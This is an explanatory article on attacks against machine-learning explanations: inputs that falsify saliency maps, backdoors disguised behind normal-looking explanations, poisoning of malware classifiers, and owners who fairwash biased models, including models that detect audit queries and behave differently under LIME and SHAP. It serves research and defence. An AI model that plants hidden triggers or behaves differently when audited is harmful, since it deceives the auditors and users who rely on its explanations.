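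This can be explained by the shape of the set of inputs that give the same output. With two features, this set is like a contour line on a map, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. An attacker who must keep the prediction constant has to stay on the contour. The uphill direction is the same everywhere along a straight contour, but where the contour bends sharply, a small change to the input can reverse it.

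Curvature is the rate at which that direction turns. For two inputs p and p₀ on the same contour, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, p₀)

where n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ_max is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and d is the distance between the inputs measured along the contour. For the lender, the inputs with equal scores form a flat plane. The curvature is zero, and so is the largest possible change in the gradient.

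The contours of the sine example are wavy lines with a curvature of 1,000 at each crest. The two points are only 0.0314 apart in a straight line, but the contour between them extends out by 0.1 and back, so the distance along it is about 0.204. Over that distance, the gradient turns by 169 degrees. Two inputs can therefore look almost identical and still be far apart along the contour. Dombrowski and colleagues give this as one reason why such similar images can have very different explanations.

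ReLU networks are an extreme case because the curvature at a kink is infinite. The theorem therefore applies to softplus networks, whose rounded corners have a sharpness β:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β makes the function almost identical to ReLU, and a small β makes it curve more gently. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that |λ_max| is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights, so a smaller β guarantees a more stable explanation.

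The theorem gives an upper bound on how much an explanation can change. It proves that explanations are stable where curvature is low, but high curvature does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. The evidence that attacks succeed there comes from the experiments. The proof also covers only gradient explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues saw the same behaviour in experiments on methods that pass relevance backwards through the network, but they left the theory of those methods to future work.

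### A wrong prediction with a normal explanation

A linear model is safe from the attack above but exposed to one that changes the prediction and preserves the explanation. In the previous section, a dishonest applicant obtained a loan by declaring a debt of 0.375 instead of 0.6. The lender's gradient is the same for both applications, so the applicant needs no extra effort to preserve the explanation, and a loan officer who examined it would find no sign of tampering.

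Producing this result with a neural network takes an attacker some effort. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) developed ADV², a family of attacks that mislead a network and its explanation method at the same time. The attacks worked on a range of networks and explanation methods, and they warned that explanations may offer only a false sense of security. They suggest that one possible cause is a gap between prediction and interpretation. An explanation captures only part of what the network does, so an attacker has some freedom to manipulate the prediction and the explanation separately.

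A study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology measured how often such attacks succeed. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, attacked Grad-CAM explanations of a small network, ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10. Their attacks minimise a weighted sum

(1 − γ) × L_pred + γ × L_expl

in which the first term measures failure to get the desired prediction and the second measures failure to get the desired explanation. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction and keeps the heatmap as it was. A prediction-preserving attack does the reverse, and a dual attack changes both. Where the attack called for a particular false heatmap, they used a plain square, which is easy to recognise and unlike any normal Grad-CAM result.

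The undefended network classified 91.9% of unaltered images correctly. The explanation-preserving attack reduced its accuracy to 0% but barely changed the heatmaps. The dual attack also reduced accuracy to 0%, and 99.8% of the heatmaps came close enough to the square to count as falsified. Seven people had set the threshold for closeness by judging sample heatmaps.

The explanation-preserving attack succeeded fully when Hahnemann and colleagues aimed it at the wrong class that the network already considered most likely. Pushing the network as far as possible from the right answer had left accuracy at 62.8%. The reward for that strategy keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in its mistake, so it outweighs the term for preserving the explanation.

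### How much access the attacker needs

The methods of Ghorbani and Dombrowski both require white-box access, because their search relies on calculating how the explanation responds to every pixel. Hahnemann and colleagues also assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, including any defence built into it.

Black-box attacks don't need access to the model's internals. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) designed one for security systems in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a test of the consistency, accuracy and confidence of gradient-based explanations on tabular data. Hahnemann and colleagues class it with the attacks that preserve the prediction. Such attacks are in one respect harder to hide in tabular security data, because a table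 has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel. Tamam and colleagues also designed a black-box attack, AttaXAI, which targets images. They tested it on two datasets, four models and five explanation methods.

The simplest of these attacks needs no search at all. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assume that the attacker sees only the system's predictions and explanations, and has some images of other classes to submit. Suppose the system classifies a picture as a dog, with "cat" as the runner-up. The attacker picks a picture that the system very confidently classifies as a cat, asks for its explanation, and notes which pixels contributed most. The attacker then blends those pixels faintly into the dog picture:

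new pixel = (1 − α) × dog pixel + α × cat pixel

All other pixels stay the same. Pesce and colleagues tested values of α from 0.03 to 0.15 on ImageNet pictures, using two networks and three explanation methods. At equal α, the blended pixels changed the explanations much more than random noise did. The effect was greater on a vision transformer than on an older type of network. The altered pictures were slightly less faithful to the originals than the noisy ones were.

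This attack gives less control than the white-box methods, because the attacker cannot choose what the new explanation will look like. It also needs more access than "black-box" suggests, because the system must return a detailed explanation for any image the attacker submits. A service that returned only labels would be immune to this attack.

An attacker who only wants to change a prediction can also use an explanation, such as the lender's gradient, as a guide. The refused applicant needs another 0.18 points. Debt has the largest weight, so falsifying it alone requires a smaller change, 0.225, than falsifying any other single feature. The signs of the weights show which direction to move each feature. Changing all three at once requires only 0.1125 each, which might attract less attention than one larger change.

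*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) groups attacks on explanations in cybersecurity into fairwashing, manipulation and backdoor-enabled manipulation. These attacks require different kinds of access. A backdoor depends on a trigger planted during training, and fairwashing is mainly available to whoever controls the model or the explanation method. An outsider without either kind of access can only alter the input.

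### Smoothing and combining explanations

The curvature argument suggests rounding off the kinks as a defence. Dombrowski and colleagues keep the original ReLU network for predictions but calculate the explanation on a copy that uses softplus with a small β instead of ReLU. Lowering β recovered the original explanation from manipulated images for all six methods. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the explanations of several noisy copies of the input, had a similar effect, but it typically takes 10 to 50 passes through the network, whereas the softplus version takes one.

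An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed explanation directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, the resulting maps resembled the attacker's target much less closely, so smoothing made the attack harder without ruling it out.

In the sine example, if x₂ is shifted at random many times with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average gradient is about (1, 0.11) at the first point and (1, −0.11) at the second. The flip is now negligible, and x₁ correctly appears as the feature that drives the output overall. But the smoothed explanation hides the model's steep response to tiny changes in x₂. A developer looking for weaknesses in the model might want the original gradient, while the smoothed one would probably be more useful to an applicant.

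A defender can also combine several explanation methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack that falsified one method's map, while the average of three alternative methods was more resistant. However, the attacker had targeted only the one method. An attacker who knew the full combination could target all of its methods at once, although that should be harder. A defender could also choose methods unpredictably, so that an attacker would have to guess which ones to target. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 methods in the literature.

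### Adversarial training

Unlike smoothing and averaging, adversarial training changes the model itself. This standard defence against evasion attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered images. Researchers have proposed explanation-aware versions that also penalise the model when an attack changes its explanation.

Hahnemann and colleagues compared three common forms of ordinary adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) with explanation-aware extensions of each, marked with an X. They also included three earlier defences designed for explanations. RAR trains on worst-case attacks, while ATEX and CRC train on milder disturbances. The table gives results for the attack that keeps the prediction but turns the heatmap into a square. The explanation-aware versions and RAR used this same attack during training.

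| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Heatmaps falsified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated the false heatmaps, even though it doesn't use explanations. Most of the specialised defences did far worse. The exception was X-TRADES, which stopped the attack while lowering accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 to 17 for the ordinary methods. But when an attacker targeted the prediction and the heatmap together, the same X-TRADES model classified only 3% of images correctly.

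The table makes explanation-aware training look worse than it is. Hahnemann and colleagues report that their search for good training settings failed for most methods in this scenario. When trained against dual attacks instead, the explanation-aware methods cut the share of falsified heatmaps to 1.3% or less. They were slightly more accurate than the ordinary methods on unaltered images and slightly less accurate under attack. The two approaches perform about equally well in this comparison, but the explanation-aware one takes roughly six times as long to train. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that the extra effort currently brings little or no benefit.

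The Karlsruhe researchers do not know why ordinary adversarial training protects explanations so well. One possible reason, based on Dombrowski's geometry, is that a network that has learned to ignore small changes may also have flatter contours, but the Karlsruhe experiments did not measure curvature. They covered only one explanation method and one small network on images of 32 × 32 pixels, yet took about 16,320 hours of computing on specialised processors. Whether the result holds for larger models is unknown.

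Adversarial training can come close to stopping false explanations of correct predictions, but an attacker can still produce a wrong prediction with a normal heatmap for most images. Under this explanation-preserving attack, the networks with ordinary adversarial training classified only 31% to 38% of images correctly.

### When would a person be deceived?

These experiments compare explanations numerically, but an attack on an explanation succeeds only if a person believes the result. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) point out that someone who sees the input, prediction and explanation together may notice that they do not fit. If a network labels a dog as a truck and its heatmap still highlights the dog's head, the heatmap may reveal the attack. A convincing heatmap would have to highlight something that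 could pass for part of a truck.

How hard it is to deceive someone with a false explanation depends on their expertise. A user who knows nothing about the task will accept any explanation. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of banking, where the criteria are often secret and the applicant has nothing to compare the explanation with. A user with moderate knowledge might not be able to diagnose a skin cancer but would expect the explanation to highlight the dark spot, so the false explanation has to highlight it too. An expert will recognise a plainly wrong prediction or explanation, so the attacker needs an ambiguous input, such as a photograph of two objects that the network classifies as the minor object, with a heatmap that highlights that object.

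An attacker can exploit an expert's mistakes. If a doctor has misread a scan that the model classifies correctly, the attacker can alter the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor. Vadillo and colleagues call this a human error confirmation attack. The doctor has no reason to be suspicious, because the false output is what they expected.

The purpose of the explanation matters as much as the reader's skill. A self-driving car acts before anyone can read an explanation, so an attacker would care only about the prediction. An applicant who has been refused a loan already knows the decision, so the explanation may matter more to them. A false explanation could lead them to correct the wrong problem. It could also attribute a legitimate refusal to race or religion and so discredit an honest lender.

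Vadillo and colleagues argued for these conclusions but did not test them on people. The seven annotators in Karlsruhe judged only whether a heatmap resembled a square, not whether it would have fooled them. The 99.8% success rate therefore measures control over the explanation. It probably overstates how many people the attack would deceive, because a square in the corner of a picture might well make a careful user suspicious.

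## How can a backdoor be hidden behind a normal explanation?

An attacker who interferes with training can plant a backdoor once, rather than work out a new alteration for each input. The backdoor has no effect until someone adds its trigger to an input. Ordinary backdoors change only the prediction, and researchers hoped that explanations would expose them. More recent backdoors also change the explanation.

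### An ordinary backdoor

Let x ⊕ T stand for an input x with the trigger T added, and f′ for the model with the backdoor. An ordinary backdoor meets two conditions:

f′(x) ≈ f(x) for inputs without the trigger

f′(x ⊕ T) = c for every input x

where c is the class the attacker wants. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network and pays a contractor to train it. The contractor makes the network approve every application in which the declared income ends in a particular string of digits. No past application contains that string, so the lender's accuracy tests look normal. The old formula could not have hidden such a rule, because anyone could read its three weights.

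*CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in tabular data, lists three ways to plant one. The attacker can add poisoned records to the training data, change the training code so that it inserts the trigger, or directly alter the finished model's parameters. A past borrower might get false records into the lender's files, but only someone with access like the contractor's could change the code or the parameters.

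### Can an explanation find the trigger?

If adding a small yellow square to any picture makes a network classify it as a tench, a good saliency map should highlight the square. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, progress in explanation methods raised expectations that these methods could uncover attacks such as backdoors.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested this idea in *What Do You See?* Researchers usually have no true explanation to compare a saliency map with, but a backdoor provides one because they know where they put the trigger. The team planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet classifiers by poisoning the training data. Half the networks had one target class and a grey square as the trigger, and half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger colour, texture or shape. The team ran seven explanation methods on 100 test images and drew a box around the region each method highlighted.

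One of their measures was the overlap between this box and the trigger, divided by the total area the two covered. Another was the recovery rate, the share of images that the network classified correctly after they replaced everything in the box with the original pixels. The table gives recovery rates for four of the methods when the trigger was a 40 × 40 square in the corner.

| Explanation method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
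|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 45% | 79% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 13% | 100% | 63% |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LIME | 75% | 68% | 86% |

No method was best on every network. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small area inside it on the other two networks, where the rest of the trigger still caused the wrong prediction. LIME did best overall, with recovery rates close to 100% on most of the networks with eight targets, where the triggers were small. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover an entire trigger, but in their measurements its average overlap with the trigger was never above 0.70 and was sometimes below 0.2.

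Backdoors in language models can also leave traces in the explanations these models write of their own outputs. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found that backdoors made these explanations worse, and that explanations for clean and poisoned inputs differed consistently. The paper suggests using these differences for detection but does not address how much computation this would take.

Both studies used backdoors built to change predictions, with no attempt to disguise the explanations. Their results therefore show how well explanations work against an attacker who ignores them.

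### An extra channel in Grad-CAM

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, showed that a trigger can control an explanation without affecting the prediction. They attacked Grad-CAM, whose heatmap is a sum of feature maps weighted by their average gradients. They added one map to the 512 in their VGG-16 network. This map contained the picture they wanted the heatmap to show, and they made its values and gradient so much larger than the others' that it dominated the sum.

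A map with a huge gradient would normally also have a huge effect on the score. To prevent this, Viering and colleagues passed the map through a sawtooth function, which repeatedly rises steeply and drops back to zero. The function's value never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The ripple in the previous section's example also barely changed the output but dominated the gradient.

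The backdoor uses a small detector that fills the extra map only when the image contains a smiley sticker. The heatmap then highlights the stickers, which have nothing to do with how the network classified the picture. For images without stickers, the heatmap is the same as the original network's. The original and backdoored networks both had 71.6% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, which fell to 69.0% when three stickers were added to each image.

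The backdoor requires extra components, so a developer who compared the network's structure with a standard VGG-16 would probably notice them. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) avoids the extra components by training the behaviour into the network with a penalty on its saliency maps. One version of the attack produces a chosen change in the map, and another reduces the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest.

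### Three forms of disguise

*Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) extended the idea to backdoors that control both the prediction and the explanation. These backdoors change the network's weights but not its structure. They take three forms, and in all three the model behaves like the original when the trigger is absent.

A fooling backdoor changes only the explanation. With r as the explanation the attacker wants to show,

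f′(x ⊕ T) = f(x) and g(f′, x ⊕ T) ≈ r

A red-herring backdoor changes the prediction and directs the explanation to something irrelevant:

f′(x ⊕ T) = c and g(f′, x ⊕ T) ≈ r

A full-disguise backdoor changes the prediction but produces the explanation that the original model would have given for the input without the trigger:

f′(x ⊕ T) = c and g(f′, x ⊕ T) ≈ g(f, x)

In the lender's case, the contractor's network could approve an application because of the digits in the income field. With a red herring, the explanation would give a long time in the job as the reason, whatever the application contained. Full disguise would show the applicant's usual explanation, with debt counting heavily against them. A loan officer might well question an approval with that explanation, so the red herring would be more convincing here. Full disguise works better for images, because a heatmap on a dog's head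 looks plausible for many labels.

To plant the backdoor, Noppel and colleagues took a well-trained network and continued training it on a mixture of ordinary images and images with the trigger. This training minimised a weighted sum of each image's prediction error and explanation error, like the one Hahnemann and colleagues used in their attacks on inputs, but adjusted the network's weights instead of the image. The targets for ordinary images were the correct label and the original model's explanation, while the targets for images with the trigger depended on the chosen form of backdoor. As in the attacks on inputs, Noppel and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus during this training and restored ReLU afterwards.

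### How well the disguise works

The experiments used a ResNet20 network and small images from CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the image. The original network was 91.9% accurate. The table shows the results for three explanation methods: gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that propagates relevance back through the network. The explanation error is the average squared difference between the explanation and the one the attacker wanted. For the fooling and red-herring backdoors, the attacker wanted the explanation to show a plain square.

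| Backdoor | Accuracy without trigger | Prediction with trigger | Error, gradients | Error, Grad-CAM | Error, propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | 91.3–91.7% | 81.6–89.3% still correct | 0.120 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Red herring | 91.7% | 100% changed to target | 0.031 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Full disguise | 90.9–91.6% | 99.8–100% changed to target | 0.612 | 0.113 | 0.121 |

Without the trigger, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, too little to arouse suspicion. For comparison, when Noppel and colleagues trained a backdoor to falsify gradients and then examined it with Grad-CAM, the square did not appear and the error was about 1.5. Most of the errors in the table are far below that.

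Gradient explanations were the hardest to control because they consist of scattered specks, which are difficult to turn into a solid shape. The fooling backdoor for gradients also lowered accuracy on images with the trigger by about 10 percentage points. Even without the trigger, the gradient explanations differed noticeably from the original model's, with errors between 0.39 and 0.60. But a customer who buys a finished network usually has no original to compare it with.

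An explanation that shows a square is easy to notice, so Noppel and colleagues also trained networks to show a fixed, random-looking pattern as the red herring. An analyst might conclude that the explanation method had failed on that image and exclude the image from the investigation. A single network could also respond to four triggers, each with its own false explanation.

### Deceiving a malware analyst

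*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, tested a red herring on a practical task, detecting Android malware. The dataset contained about 130,000 apps, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and a neural network classified each app by features such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses. Adding them to an app does not affect how it works, and the addresses do not have to exist.

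The attack made the explanation list the ten features most common in harmless apps. Full disguise would be useless here, because an analyst would see malicious features listed for an app labelled harmless. With the trigger present, the network classified all the malware as harmless, and an average of 99.9% of the ten top-ranked features were ones the attacker had chosen.

On apps without the trigger, the network's F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, was 0.672, compared with 0.679 before the attack. Although the score barely changed, the network missed less malware and raised more false alarms. It caught 81% of the malware instead of 70%, but only 57% of the apps it flagged were malicious, down from 66%. A company that monitored false alarms separately might notice the difference.

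### Defences that rely on explanations

Full disguise is especially damaging to defences that use an explanation to locate the trigger. Noppel and colleagues tested the attack against two such defences, SentiNet and Februus.

SentiNet runs Grad-CAM on each incoming image, cuts out the highlighted region and pastes it onto clean images. If those images also get the wrong label, the region probably contains a trigger. Against an ordinary backdoor, the overlap between the highlighted region and the trigger was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. With full disguise it was below 0.01, so SentiNet was testing the wrong part of the image. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements told images with an ordinary trigger from harmless ones with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy was at most 65% for full disguise, compared with 50% for guessing.

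Februus removes the highlighted region and fills the gap with generated content. This reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%. The full-disguise backdoor still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, because Februus replaced a different region and left the trigger in place.

### Control of the training, or only of the data

Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, which is realistic for a contractor, a cloud training service or someone who publishes pretrained models. The assumption does not cover an attacker who can only supply data. In that case, the victim trains the model with an ordinary loss function, which has no term for explanations, so the attacker has to influence them indirectly.

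Noppel and Wressnegger's survey called the relevance of data poisoning to such attacks an open question. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), still describes it as open and largely unexplored, but reports several advances.

One attack, from a 2024 master's thesis, tried to plant an explanation-aware backdoor by altering only the training data. It changed each batch of images so that ordinary training would push the weights in nearly the same direction as the attacker's combined loss. This falsified explanations in some settings, but it required changing all the training data, with around 100 optimisation steps per batch. It also failed if the victim used a different model of graphics card or presented the batches in another order. An attacker is unlikely to know such details in advance, so the attack is a proof of concept rather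 than a practical threat.

Poisoning has worked better against methods that rely on queries. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, attacked LIME and SHAP by exploiting the difference between a model's decisions and its probabilities. Suppose two networks refuse exactly the same applicants, and so have the same accuracy. In the first, the probability of refusal rises steadily with debt, while in the second it is 0.9 for everyone refused. LIME fits its simple model to the probabilities, so near a typical refused applicant it would give debt a large weight for the first network and almost none for the second.

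An attacker can reshape the probabilities without moving the boundary between approval and refusal. In one attack by Hegde and colleagues, a backdoor shifts importance from the trigger to the opposite corner of the image. They carried out attacks by manipulating the model directly and by poisoning alone, adding training examples that resemble the artificial inputs LIME generates. Data poisoning can thus falsify some kinds of explanation, although the known method is fragile for gradients and Grad-CAM.

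Another approach in Noppel's thesis poisons the training data to control the prediction and alters the input to control the explanation. The attacker copies 1% of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the target label, which plants an ordinary backdoor. When using the trigger, the attacker makes faint changes to the rest of the image to produce a suitable explanation. In tests on CIFAR-10, the trigger always produced the target label. When the attacker aimed to preserve the normal Grad-CAM heatmap, the faint changes cut the explanation error from 0.124 to 0.001, lower than the 0.015 of a backdoor that required full control of training.

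This combination lets the attacker choose a different explanation for each image at the last moment, but it requires full knowledge of the finished model. When Noppel tried the altered images on other networks with the same backdoor, the trigger still worked at least 99.8% of the time, but the explanations were no longer convincing. A defence that only disrupted the faint changes would similarly expose the trigger to Grad-CAM without stopping the wrong prediction.

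### Explanations as a guide to poisoning

All of these attacks target the explanation, but an attacker can also use explanations to plant an ordinary backdoor. Severi and colleagues demonstrated this on malware classifiers, which developers often train on files from outside sources. An attacker can put a trigger into harmless files and let them reach the training set with their correct label. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, and the attacker later adds the same trigger to malware.

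The trigger has to consist of features that influence the classifier, and there may be thousands to choose from. Severi and colleagues used SHAP values to find the most influential features and decide what to set them to. They designed the method to work with any type of model and applied it to Windows programs, Android apps and PDF files. The changes also had to leave the files working.

When Severi and colleagues' attack used a 30-feature trigger and poisoned 1% of the training data, about 40% of the Android malware with the trigger escaped detection, as did 75% of the malicious PDFs, according to a Northeastern University lecture. The PDF results varied more because the dataset was small. The red-herring backdoor in Android malware succeeded every time, but the attacker had to control the training process. Severi and colleagues' attack is less reliable and does not disguise the explanations,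 but anyone who can get files into the training set can use it.

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and isolation forests search training data for outliers or suspicious clusters, but none of the three consistently found all the backdoors. Harmless software is so varied that poisoned files do not stand out clearly, especially when the attacker chooses features and values together.

Another defence is to make the explanations less useful to the attacker. *XRand*, by Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, proposes doing this with differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to limit what an output reveals. The defence is meant for online services that return an explanation with each prediction and so disclose which features matter most to the model. It would not stop an attacker who calculates SHAP values on a surrogate model, as Severi and colleagues did for Android apps.

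### Detection and repair

Comparing several explanation methods, or choosing one unpredictably, also helps against backdoors, because a backdoor trained to falsify one method's explanations usually fails to falsify those of others. Noppel and colleagues showed that an attacker can respond by training against gradients, Grad-CAM and the propagation method together, and all three then displayed the false square. But preparing for every possible method would probably take too much computation.

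Adding random noise to the input to disrupt the trigger was less successful. The network's accuracy on ordinary images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the backdoor kept working until about 2.5. Averaging explanations with SmoothGrad slightly weakened a backdoor designed for plain gradients, but the backdoor became fully effective again when Noppel and colleagues included SmoothGrad in the attacker's training.

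A hidden backdoor may leave evidence in the network's parameters. Noppel and colleagues reported in the 2022 version of their paper that explanation-aware backdoors change these parameters more than ordinary backdoors do, but they cautioned that large changes do not guarantee detection.

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) describes a way to repair attacked networks that contain batch normalisation layers, as many image networks do. These layers rescale the values in each channel to a standard mean and spread, then stretch and shift them by two learned numbers. Kadir and colleagues compared attacked networks with clean ones and found that these learned numbers hold part of the backdoor. Their repair discards the numbers and rescales each channel using only the images the network is currently processing. It requires no further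 training and no knowledge of the trigger.

On CIFAR-10 with Grad-CAM, the repair cut the success rate of a red-herring backdoor from 100% to 1% and raised the network's accuracy on images with the trigger from 10% to 84%. It cut the success rate of full disguise from 100% to below 1%. For the fooling backdoor, it lowered the explanation error from 0.33 to 0.05. Results were similar on a dataset of traffic signs.

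The repair is less reliable for networks whose backdoors target plain gradients. On the traffic signs, one such full-disguise backdoor still succeeded 57% of the time after the repair. The method also works best when the network processes more than five images at once.

More seriously, the repair only applies to networks with batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues found that all three forms of backdoor also work in networks without it, and leave defending those networks to future work. An attacker who expected the repair might also try to keep the backdoor out of the learned numbers. Kadir and colleagues argue that this would reduce accuracy on ordinary images and so make the attack easier to detect.

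## What if the owner of the system falsifies the explanations?

In the attacks described so far, the owner of the system was usually a victim of an outsider who altered inputs or a supplier who planted a backdoor. But an owner may also want to deceive applicants and auditors about how a model works. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that regulation and public image only push a company to appear fair.

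*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". In XAI, it usually means giving explanations that make a biased model look fair. Charmet and colleagues count it as an integrity attack, which fits the definition because people receive false explanations from a system that appears to work normally. Because the system's owner carries out the attack, security measures that keep intruders out don't prevent it.

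### Choosing a convenient explanation

Suppose the lender secretly subtracts 0.2 from every woman's score. A woman with values of 0.6 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.5 for years in the job would have scored 0.04 under the original formula and got the loan. She now scores −0.16, and the lender refuses her.

The lender can hide the reason for its decision without lying. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan as a man, and would also have got it with an income of 0.87. Both counterfactuals are true, but the lender shows her only the second. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that does the same, telling applicants from a disfavoured group that they needed double the income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) traces this risk to the many valid counterfactuals that one decision can have, which let the owner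 choose the one the applicant sees.

### A fair-looking copy of an unfair model

An owner can do something similar with a readable surrogate of the whole model. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program called LaundryML that searches for surrogates fairer than the model they supposedly explain. Its surrogates are rule lists, which are series of if-then rules that a reader applies in order until one fits. The program looks for lists that minimise

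(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K

where disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different predictions, K is the number of rules, and β and λ set the priorities. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The program produces many candidates, and the owner picks the most convenient.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on random forests trained on two datasets. Those trained on US census records predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and those trained on records of offenders in Florida predicted who would reoffend within two years. On the census data, the best surrogate agreed with the model for 90.8% of people but cut the gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058. On the offender data, the racial gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the surrogate agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time.

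The method works because a surrogate doesn't have to match the model exactly, and the owner chooses where the two differ. Changing the predictions for 7.2% of the women would be enough to reduce the census gap by 0.072. The surrogate disagreed with the model about 9.2% of all the people, which is more than this change requires.

Falsifying the explanation of a single decision is easier still. For each of 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions in the census data, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same prediction as the model and showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

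An auditor can check whether the surrogate is equally faithful to the model for each group. If it matched the lender's decisions for 99% of men but only 85% of women, the auditor should be suspicious. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking* cautions that any imperfect surrogate will show some difference, and that auditors cannot eliminate fairwashing. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that fairwashed surrogates could also justify decisions about new people. They suggest calculating how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, a fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair.

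### A model that recognises the test

With LIME and SHAP, an auditor can calculate the explanations independently by querying the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that an owner can still control the result. Both methods rely on artificial inputs, which are often unrealistic. By mixing values from different applicants, for example, SHAP might create a 22-year-old who has been in the same job for 30 years. A model that recognises such inputs can treat them differently:

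e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model, ψ is a harmless one, and e is the combination that the owner submits for audit. Slack and colleagues built the detector by generating artificial records from real ones and training a random forest to tell them apart. Real applicants get the biased model's decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless model.

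They tested the attack with biased models that used only race or gender. The harmless model used a single unrelated feature. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the version designed for SHAP still gave the biased model's decision on real records.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Biased decisions kept (SHAP version) |
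|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions designed for LIME kept all of the biased decisions. The attack worked less well against SHAP, because SHAP's contributions must add up to a fixed total and so tend to spread across several features. The detector also mistook some real records for artificial ones, so the owner's system gave those people the harmless model's decision instead of the biased one.

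*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) refers to the scandal over Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. As the title suggests, the remedy is to query the model on more realistic inputs. Slack and colleagues' own measurements support this idea, since both LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race first when the detector was too weak to distinguish artificial records from real ones.

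Researchers are still studying this attack. *SHLIME* (2025) uses the COMPAS experiment as the reference point for a new defence. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack to test whether false explanations can be detected. The biased model and its disguised versions belong to the same Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions, so comparing their predictions on real data would not reveal the disguise.

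### Retraining the model

An owner can also change a model's explanations without adding a detector. Suppose the lender codes gender as g, with 0 for men and 1 for women, and subtracts

0.2 × (3g² − 2g³)

from the score. This equals 0 for men and 0.2 for women, so the discrimination is the same as before. But the slope of the expression is 1.2 × g × (1 − g), which is zero at both 0 and 1. A gradient explanation would therefore give gender no importance for any applicant. The whole change happens between 0 and 1, where there are no applicants. An auditor who switched g from 0 to 1 and compared the scores would find the penalty immediately.

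Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, trained neural networks to behave in a similar way. They took a finished network and retrained it to minimise

L + (α / n) × Σ |∂L/∂xⱼ|

where L is the ordinary training loss, xⱼ is the sensitive feature, the sum covers all n training records, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term penalises the network whenever a small change in the sensitive feature would affect the loss.

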